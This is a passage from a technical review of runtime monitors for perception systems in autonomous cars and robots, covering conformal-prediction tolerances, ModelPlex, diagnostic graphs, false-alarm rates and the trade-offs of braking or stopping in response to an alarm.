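When a part changes and no new measurements exist yet, an engineer can widen the set by judgement. This is a quick safeguard, but it provides no statistical guarantee. The same is true when an engineer adds "a bit extra" to a perception monitor's tolerance to allow for snow, without any recordings made in snow.

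A reachable set can also be too lenient if the monitor checks each moment separately. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a pendulum at rest. A single disturbance moves it a small distance to the left or right, and it is still there at the next step. Both positions are possible at each step, so reports that place it on the right and then on the left pass both checks, although no real run makes that jump. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence of outputs. A monitor should likewise check that a single possible motion fits all the recent reports.

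The pendulum test also had a known gap between model and reality, because the simulated "real" pendulum was 5% longer than the modeled one. The team repeated the fitting 2,400 times, using 50 to 200 recorded runs each time. The fitted model covered a smaller share of new runs than guaranteed in 5 repetitions, while the guarantee allowed for 24. A model fitted to 500 runs is almost certain to cover at least 95% of new runs, and raising that to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

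These figures describe correct behaviour that falls outside the set, which would cause false alarms in a perception monitor. Neither the brake tests nor the pendulum tests measured how many perception errors such sets would hide.

### Tolerances from a probability model

A worst-case tolerance assumes that every error reaches its limit at the same time and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, that is unlikely. A probability model, such as the one behind the innovation test, adds variances instead:

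σ² = σ²(new report) + σ²(starting error) + σ²(model error).

The limits for the half-second prediction in the table were 0.20, 0.45 and 1.00 metres, which add up to 1.65 metres. If each limit is three standard deviations of an independent, normally distributed error, three standard deviations of the total error are only 1.11 metres. A tolerance of 1.11 metres would then reject 0.27% of correct reports.

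With a tolerance of three standard deviations, the monitor catches an error as large as the tolerance about half the time and an error twice as large about 99.9% of the time.

The calculation does not hold if the model error is systematic. A wrong friction coefficient shifts every residual in the same direction, so the errors do not behave like independent noise. In the pushing experiments on Delrin, nearly all of the 1992 model's error was systematic. The tolerance would have to be well over 5 cm if that error were left in the residual, but could be about 1 cm if it were subtracted first.

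### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the tolerance from recorded residuals, without assuming a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The engineer collects k residuals from situations in which human labels confirm that the report was correct, sorts them from smallest to largest and chooses an error rate α. The tolerance is the residual with rank

⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new correct report then exceeds the tolerance with a probability of at most α.

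With 999 residuals and an error rate of 0.1%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the tolerance is the largest residual. If nothing distinguishes a new residual from the 999 old ones, all 1,000 are equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the tolerance one time in 1,000. With 998 residuals, the formula still gives rank 999, but there is no 999th residual, so no finite tolerance guarantees the 0.1% error rate.

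A tolerance equal to the largest residual is fragile. If a labeller misplaced one car by 3 metres, the tolerance could rise to about 3 metres. Real perception errors left in the calibration data also raise the tolerance until the monitor accepts them. At an error rate of 1%, the tolerance would be the tenth-largest residual, and one bad label would barely change it.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For about one in seven sets of size 999, the actual rate is above 0.2%.

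The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old residuals and the new one would not change their joint probability. Many ordinary changes violate it:

- Rain makes cars brake more gently than they did in recordings from dry roads, so the engine's predictions are farther off.
- Wear changes the machine and its sensors, for example when a camera shifts slightly in its mount.
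- A new site has other slopes, road surfaces and vehicles.

Ward and colleagues, who used conformal prediction in their cable monitor, warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in surroundings or operator behaviour undermine the guarantee, and they say recalibration is needed. An engineer can calibrate separately for rain, but an error rate of 0.1% would again require at least 999 residuals, all recorded in rain.

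### One check or a whole journey

A limit on false alarms for a single check becomes much weaker over a whole journey. If each check has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks can be as high as nα. At ten frames per second, a monitor checks one object 1,000 times in 100 seconds. With α = 0.1%, nα is then 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over those 100 seconds.

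To obtain a guarantee per journey, the engineer can take the largest residual from each recorded journey and apply the rank formula to those values. Successive frames resemble one another and so are not exchangeable, but this method only requires whole journeys to be. However, 999 journeys take much longer to record than 999 frames. Ward and colleagues' cable monitor also uses one score per run. Because each threshold is set from seven runs, the monitor cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight.

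A guarantee per journey also needs a wider tolerance, and how much wider depends on how often large residuals occur. The table assumes residuals with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, one object and a journey of one hour, or 36,000 checks, which it treats as independent. The last column uses the heavy-tailed distribution that Dalevi and Sjöberg chose for a real perception system's measurement noise:

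| Chance of a false alarm | Tolerance, normal distribution | Tolerance, Student's t with four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per check | 0.33 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.1% per journey | 0.56 m | 8.6 m |

The stricter guarantee adds 23 centimetres to the tolerance if the residuals are normally distributed, but with heavy tails the tolerance grows to 8.6 metres, which hides nearly every position error that matters. The real tail may be shorter than this distribution suggests, but confirming this would take a very large number of recordings. It is usually better to accept a higher false-alarm rate per check and require several violations before the system reacts.

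### Two sensor streams in a simulated factory

*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, MEMOCODE 2024) applies conformal prediction to a monitor that compares two sensors. The case study is a simulated factory floor with five workers and five fixed robot arms. A positioning system locates each worker by a radio tag, and a camera with a neural network independently estimates the same positions.

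The monitor runs every 0.02 seconds. It treats a worker's position as consistent if the two estimates have stayed within 5 cm of each other for the past half second. While they agree, the robots work normally. When they disagree, the controller assumes the worker could have moved at top speed in any direction since the last consistent position. If the worker could have crossed the virtual fence around a robot, that robot stops.

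Two sensors can agree and both be wrong, so the team also tested a rule that whenever the two estimates are consistent, both must have been within 0.8 metres of the true position throughout the half-second window. For each of 1,000 simulated 60-second runs, they calculated the smallest margin by which the rule held for any worker. Conformal prediction then gave a lower bound of 0.098 on that margin in a new run, which means that when a worker's estimates agree, their error is at most about 0.70 metres.

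The probability attached to this bound is not entirely clear because the paper uses δ for both the 5 cm tolerance and the failure probability. If the failure probability is also 0.05, the bound holds for 95% of runs and comes from rank ⌈1,001 × 0.95⌉ = 951. The printed rule also lacks an "always" operator and applies at time 0, so taken literally it covers only the start of each run. The surrounding text suggests that it should cover all 60 seconds.

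The rule also counts as satisfied whenever the two estimates disagree, which may happen often. The camera delivers an image every 0.2 seconds, and a worker walking at 1.5 m/s moves 30 cm in that time. If the monitor compares a new radio position with the last camera position, it will find the two inconsistent for most walking workers, even when both sensors are perfect. Interpolating between camera images would solve this, but the monitor would have to wait for the next image. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how often the robots stopped, so the result does not show whether the factory could work normally under this monitor.

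All 1,000 calibration runs also came from the simulator, which gave the radio positions random, bell-shaped errors. In a real factory, metal surfaces reflect radio signals and machines block them, so errors can persist in one place. The guarantee would hold in the factory only if real runs were exchangeable with simulated ones, which is doubtful given the gap between simulation and reality. The design does not depend on the simulator, so an engineer could recalibrate it with recordings from the factory floor.

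### ModelPlex and the meaning of a mismatch

Engineers sometimes prove that a controller is safe, for example that a water tank can never overflow. Such a proof is about a model of the system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a method for checking the model's adequacy during operation. The method derives a runtime monitor from the model used in the proof, along with a proof that the monitor is correct.

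The monitor asks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. Answering that directly would mean solving differential equations while the machine runs. ModelPlex instead uses a theorem prover in advance to turn the question into simple arithmetic. For the tank, let x₀ be the previous water level, x the current one, m the maximum, f the inflow and t the time that has passed, with at most T seconds between control decisions. The resulting conditions are:

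| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/T | the controller chose an inflow that cannot overfill the tank before its next decision |
| x = x₀ + ft | the water level changed as the model predicts |
| x₀ ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T | the levels are possible and the controller ran on time |

Related monitors check a command before it takes effect, including whether it could become dangerous if the real system departs from the model by up to a stated amount. When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. The safety guarantee requires this departure to be limited, because no fallback can be proven safe for a system that might behave in any way.

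A check based on the water-level equation needs some tolerance because the equation ignores effects such as the influence of the level on the flow. If the equation predicts 51 litres and the gauge shows 48, the tank may be leaking, a valve may be stuck or the gauge may be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer give similar explanations for a mismatch, including a wrong control action, unexpected physical behaviour, sensor uncertainty and use outside the intended conditions.

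ModelPlex and a perception monitor can therefore run the same comparison and draw opposite conclusions, because ModelPlex relies on the measurements to test the model and a perception monitor does the reverse. If a car ahead slows less than the engine predicts, the perception system may have misjudged the car's speed, the road may be icy, or both may be true.

A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), added sensor uncertainty. If each reading is within Δ of the true value, the monitor accepts two readings when some pair of possible true values fits the model. Two readings of a constant quantity can therefore differ by up to 2Δ and still be accepted.

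Checking only successive pairs can hide slow drift, just as resetting a simulated copy to every report does. Over n steps, the true value can depart from the model by up to 2Δ(n + 1). The remedy is to keep a running range of values that fit all the readings so far. Suppose an aircraft flies at constant speed, Δ is 0.1 and the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8:

| Reading | Possible true values from this reading | Values that fit all readings so far |
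|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | none |

Each pair of successive readings passes, but no constant speed fits all four, so the sequence fails the running check at the fourth reading. That check catches a slow drift without lowering the tolerance for any single reading.

The proofs assume that every sensor reading is within Δ of the truth. Monitoring a learned perception system tests that assumption. A failed check therefore shows that the model is wrong or that the perception system's error exceeded Δ.

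### Is an approximate simulator useless as a reference?

A monitor that treats one simulated path as the truth can't reliably correct a perception system if the simulator is known to be inaccurate. Any mismatch might come from the simulator, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for its errors would also hide the perception errors that matter. For example, if the simulator places a tumbling box in one spot and the perception system reports it half a metre away, the perception system's estimate may well be the better one.

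The argument does not hold for a monitor that uses a set of outcomes, because rejecting a report does not require an accurate prediction. Let R be the set of states the object can really reach and R̄ a larger set that contains R. The true state lies in R, and so in R̄, which means that a report outside R̄ by more than its stated accuracy is false. Or uses the same reasoning for robot forecasts and notes that such an outer approximation is enough for rejection. Enlarging the set makes the monitor miss more false reports, but every alarm remains justified.

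For example, suppose a car can brake at no more than 7 m/s², but the engineer sets the check's limit at 10. A car moving at 20 m/s must then travel at least 16.5 metres in the next second, but the check only requires 15. If the position error is well below 3 metres, the check can reject a report that the car travelled 12 metres. A report of 15.5 metres is also false, but the check accepts it because of the looser limit.

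The reply depends on R̄ containing R, and running the simulator many times does not guarantee that. Even after a thousand runs with different friction values, the real outcome may lie between or beyond the simulated ones. If every run uses the same faulty contact calculation, as when the can flew out of its basket in PhysX, they may all be wrong. A sound set needs limits that hold in every case, such as the greatest possible deceleration, or a calculation that encloses all outcomes instead of sampling them. A set fitted to recordings gives only a statistical guarantee for conditions similar to those recorded.

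The set must also be narrow enough to be useful. In the earlier example of the car at 20 m/s, a one-frame check is certain to catch errors of more than a metre, so it could reveal a car reported in the wrong lane. A two-second check is only certain to catch errors of more than 35 metres, so it would add almost nothing. An approximate simulator is therefore most useful as a reference for short predictions and firm physical limits.

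Errors within a check's tolerance can go undetected, so the planner has to allow for them. In Mitsch and Platzer's safety proofs, the monitor needs only one possible true state that explains the measurements, but the controller must be safe for every possible true state. If a check can miss position errors of up to a metre, a car that relies on it should keep an extra metre of distance.

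## From an alarm to a diagnosis and a response

A monitor runs its checks on every object in every frame, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms. With 20 objects and ten frames per second, a single check runs 720,000 times an hour. If it wrongly reports a violation once in 100,000 runs, it produces about seven false alarms an hour. Suppose that once every ten hours the perception system makes a dangerous error that this check can detect. Even if the check catches every such error, it raises 72 false alarms for each correct one. If the car braked hard at every alarm, about 99% of that braking would be unnecessary.

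### Waiting for confirmation

Besides widening the tolerance, an engineer can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait for several violations in a row. If a false violation has probability q in each frame and the frames are independent, three in a row have probability q³. If each violation instead has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, a run of at least three begins with probability q/8:

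| False violations | Violations per hour | Alarms per hour, independent frames | Alarms per hour, half of violations continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 checks | 7,200 | 0.7 | 900 |
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 7.2 | practically none | 0.9 |

Confirmation therefore works very well against random noise but much less well against persistent causes, and against some it does nothing. For example, separate boxes around the tractor and trailer of an articulated lorry overlap in every frame, so waiting longer does not help.

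Waiting for a third violation also delays the response. At ten frames per second, the third violation can come up to 0.3 seconds after the error begins, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 4.5 metres in that time. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop. If the error begins 16 metres before a pedestrian, the car would stop just in time if it braked at once, but would hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) if it braked 4.5 metres later.

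Intermittent errors can go entirely unconfirmed. If a check fails in 70% of the frames during an error, independently from frame to frame, the chance of three failures in a row within five frames is only 55%. Requiring any three failures in five frames instead raises this to 84%, but random noise then causes about six times as many false alarms.

### Good rankings and frequent warnings

An experiment with a simulated robot shows that a monitor can score well in a test and still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot-arm movements. OpenVLA produces no scene state, so the monitor uses the network's activations instead of checking physical constraints. The robot completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal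 images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

The monitor scores every time step. Mahato and Ren tested whether the last 15 steps before a failure scored higher than other steps in the same failed episodes. The AUROC was 0.972 with the black rectangle, which the monitor had been trained on, and 0.689 when the camera image shifted around instead. Both figures compare moments within failed episodes, so they do not measure how well the monitor separates failed episodes from successful ones. The 0.972 is probably also inflated, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions.

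Mahato and Ren set a score threshold that 5% of steps with normal images exceed, and the monitor issued a warning when two steps in a row exceeded it. It still issued 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images. Some of these may have been justified, because the robot often failed with normal images too. But if the warnings were spread at random, only about 4% of episodes would have none, so a robot that stopped at the first warning would hardly ever finish a task.

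Requiring two steps in a row above the threshold helped less than it would have against random noise. Each warning lasted three steps, and warnings covered 2.63% of all steps, which implies about 380 steps per episode. If steps were independent, two in a row would exceed the threshold about once per episode. The actual number of warnings is more than three times as high, so high scores must cluster.

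### Finding the faulty module

Even a correct alarm rarely identifies the cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late, and each cause needs a different correction. Similarly, a mismatch between the lidar and camera detectors does not show which one is wrong.

Several such comparisons can narrow down the cause. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a method for diagnosing faults in computers whose processors test one another. In its diagnostic graph, each node is a module, such as the camera detector, and each edge is a consistency test between two modules. One way to find the faults is to look for the smallest set of modules whose faults would explain all the failed tests.

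Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, use an example with three modules: a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion program that merges their object lists. One test compares the lidar and camera lists, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. If the tests are reliable and at most one module is faulty, the results identify it:

| Lidar and camera | Camera and fusion | Faulty module |
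|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | none |
| fail | pass | lidar detector |
| fail | fail | camera detector |
| pass | fail | fusion program |

If more than one module can be faulty at once, two failed tests have five possible explanations: the camera detector alone, any two of the modules, or all three. This matters in practice because errors spread from one module to the next. Suppose the lidar detector reports a ghost, the fusion program accepts it, and the camera detector reports nothing. Both tests fail, and the smallest explanation is a camera fault, even though only the camera detector is right. A third test between lidar and fusion would not help, because it would pass when both lists contain the ghost.

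### How many faults a graph can identify

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than κ modules are faulty. Assume that a test passes when both its modules work, fails when exactly one is faulty, and may do either when both are. A graph of n modules is then κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

- κ is at most (n − 1)/2, so the faulty modules are always a minority.
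- Every module takes part in at least κ tests.
- For each whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, every group of n − 2κ + q modules shares tests with more than q modules outside the group.

With three modules, κ can be at most 1, however many tests the engineer adds. The ghost in the example involves two faults, which is over this limit. Identifying two faults requires at least five modules, and five may not be enough. In the 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues describe a ring of five processors in which each tests only the next. Suppose processor 5's test of processor 1 fails and all other tests pass. Processor 1 may be the only faulty one, but processor 2 may also be faulty, because a faulty processor 1 cannot test it reliably.

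Tests that compare outputs from different moments add information without adding sensors. A temporal diagnostic graph includes each module once per time step and has extra edges for these tests. In the example, suppose all three lists were empty one frame before the ghost appeared. The new lidar and fused lists both fail a comparison with their earlier versions, while the camera list passes. The correct explanation, that the lidar detector and the fusion program are faulty, accounts for all four failed tests and is now the smallest, because any explanation that includes the camera detector needs at least three faults.

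But the same four tests fail when a real pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the camera detector misses her. The smallest explanation is then wrong, and deleting the new object would remove a real person from the scene state. Comparisons over time therefore need the same estimate of visibility that a persistence check needs.

### Diagnostic graphs in simulated driving

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, an updated version of the 2020 paper, tested such graphs in a driving simulator with Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The scenario imitated a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. In 20 of 40 drives, a truck blocked the car's lane. Apollo failed to detect it in 14 of them and crashed each time. The monitor rated an inconsistency as severe if it concerned an object in the car's own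 lane:

| Conditions | Correct severe alarms | False severe alarms | Average time from failure to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 0% | 4.2 s |
| Night | 99.4% | 0.6% | 3.7 s |
| Rain | 91.5% | 8.5% | 4.0 s |
| Traffic | 95.0% | 5.0% | 4.1 s |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of cases or tests, but the correct and false alarms add up to 100% in every row. The percentages are therefore probably shares of the severe alarms, and they measure precision rather than the proportion of dangerous errors that the monitor caught. In rain, Apollo sometimes reported patches of wet road as obstacles. These were perception errors, so the alarms were correct, but stopping would have been unnecessary.

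A second test shows the effect of the limit on κ. Antonante and colleagues fed Apollo false GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. The monitor detected the failure in every test, but it identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases when it used two consecutive time steps, and never when it used one. The false readings had also corrupted the fused position, so there were two faults in a graph that allowed the monitor to identify only one.

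For the 2022 study, Antonante and colleagues built a graph with 18 tests that compare the number, positions and classes of objects from lidar, camera, radar and fusion. This graph can identify up to five active faults if every test is perfectly reliable, and three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty. If a test can miss any fault, the guarantee drops to zero, and tests of this kind are the easiest to build. The study therefore also includes a probabilistic version, which learns from labelled examples how often each test is wrong:

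| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Always suspect the less reliable module | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Always suspect both modules | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic graph is only 0.9 points better at diagnosis than a fixed ranking of the modules by reliability, which means little with 165 test samples. It is also worse at detecting that anything is wrong, because it can classify a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer could use the simple rule to trigger an alarm and the probabilistic graph to look for the cause.

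In ten further drives, a deer crossed the road, and the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The car needed about one second to stop. But in one drive, the alarm ended while the deer was still there. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their lists agreed. A car should therefore not return to normal driving merely because an alarm has ended.

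### What each response assumes

| Response | Assumption | Result if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last consistent estimate and enlarge it over time | the estimate was correct, and the object obeys the speed limit used | the object is outside the enlarged region |
| Keep a vanished object as a possible obstacle | the object was real | the car brakes for a ghost |
| Switch to a simpler detector | it does not share the error | both detectors miss the same object |
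| Slow down | there is enough time | the car reaches the obstacle too fast |
| Stop | standing still is safe here | another vehicle hits the car |
| Call a human | someone is attentive and has time to understand the scene | help comes too late |

The first two responses let the car keep driving, so they suit uncertain alarms. They also work without a diagnosis. For example, if two estimates of a pedestrian's position conflict, the planner can avoid both positions. This restricts the car more over time, because the region it has to avoid grows and eventually fills the road.

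A simpler detector could group lidar points into solid obstacles without classifying them. It would not have had to classify the woman in Tempe as a vehicle or a bicycle. But it reads the same lidar data as the main detector, so both may miss a very dark car that returns no pulses.

A human can resolve cases the software was not designed to handle, but not quickly. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 15 m/s travels 150 metres in that time. People may also stop taking alarms seriously if seven false ones arrive every hour. Gao and colleagues note the opposite risk, that a robot designed to ask for help less often may cost less to run but go without help when it needs it.

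Slowing down is often enough. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, proposes that a separate program check every planned movement before the machine carries it out. One of its checks compares the free distance ahead with the distance needed to stop:

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

Here v is the speed, τ the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, but something blocks its view and only 0.8 metres are reliably free. At 1 m/s, the robot would need 0.76 metres, so it could continue at that speed until its view of the aisle improved or the free distance shrank further.

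### When stopping causes a crash

Stopping in response to an alarm can cause a crash on a fast road. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The monitor raises a false alarm, and the front car brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first about 3.6 seconds after the alarm, at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s. In simulated drives by Bouferroum and colleagues, a following car also hit one that had stopped for a phantom created by a mirror.

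If the front car slows at only 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 3 metres before the driver behind matches its speed, and the cars don't collide. But if the alarm is correct, braking this gently loses most of the protection, because stopping from 30 m/s takes 225 metres at 2 m/s² and 64 metres at 7 m/s². One compromise is to brake gently at the first violation and hard only after the violation is confirmed or a second kind of check also fails.

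The right response also depends on what the car is doing. For example, the Cruise car in San Francisco should have stayed where it was after its first stop.

### Ignoring errors that do not matter

Many perception errors are harmless. For example, a missed car on the far side of a motorway barrier does not affect the vehicle's plan. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) write that failures are too frequent for a vehicle to perform a safety manoeuvre each time. Their program responds only when an error makes the planned movement riskier.

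After a check has found a probable error, the program constructs one or more corrected scenes. If the radar detected a car that is missing from the scene state, for example, a corrected scene includes that car. A trajectory predictor then estimates how the other road users could move in the reported scene and in the corrected one. Let A be the risk of the vehicle's plan in the reported scene and B its risk in the corrected one. The program calculates

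P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the plan exceeds the risk limit θ in the corrected scene, given that it stays within the limit in the reported one. For a missed car just ahead, this probability may be close to 1. For one behind a barrier, it should be close to 0, and the vehicle can carry on.

On 100 simulated failure scenarios, the program reached twice the F1 score of the best earlier method. It needs one of the corrected scenes to match the real one, so at least one module must have the right answer. If every sensor's detector misses a pedestrian, no corrected scene contains her. A wrong diagnosis would also make the corrected scenes wrong, because the program would add a ghost object or leave out a real one.

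### Measuring whether a monitor helps

Ordinary recall and precision give the same weight to a missed pedestrian in the road and a missed car behind a barrier. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) instead proposes three measures for the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost because of the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a driving monitor and counts every unnecessary intervention as a loss of availability.

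That loss can be large. In a test described in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a neural network for landing aircraft by camera made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together caught about half of the error sources but reduced availability by about 0.3. If every image counts equally in both figures, the monitors rejected roughly three usable images for every faulty one they caught.

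For a monitor that checks scene states, an engineer would need at least four measurements:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on safety-relevant errors | collect the perception system's own errors that would have made the vehicle's plan dangerous | the cost of false alarms |
| False alarms per hour | run the monitor on ordinary drives | whether the response to an alarm does harm |
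| Delay | compare the time from error to alarm with the time available to respond | errors that never cause an alarm |
| Change in outcomes | run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and its response | situations missing from the scenarios |

The second measurement takes a lot of driving. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms in 3,000 hours, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about one per 1,000 hours.

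The fourth measurement matters most, because a monitor with perfect recall can still make a vehicle more dangerous. In a hypothetical example with invented rates, undetected perception errors cause one crash every 10,000 hours, and a monitor prevents all of them. But it also raises 7.2 false alarms an hour, and one in 10,000 of the resulting emergency stops ends in a rear-end collision, so the vehicle now crashes about once every 1,400 hours. An engineer cannot rule out such a result without measuring what happens after the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulation studies that do this by replaying the same scenarios with and without a monitor, and counting both the failures it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

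Most work on diagnosis stops before the system acts on the result. In 2021, Antonante and colleagues estimated how many crashes the monitor would have prevented, without letting it brake the car. The 2022 study leaves the choice of response to later work, and the 2023 study measures whether alarms come early enough for a response.

Mahato and Ren let warnings change the robot's behaviour, but only in simple ways such as pausing or repeating the last movement. When the robot paused during each warning, the monitor's AUROC with the black rectangle fell from 0.972 to 0.815, so a monitor tested passively may be less accurate once its alarms affect the robot. Mahato and Ren do not report whether the pauses helped the robot complete more tasks.
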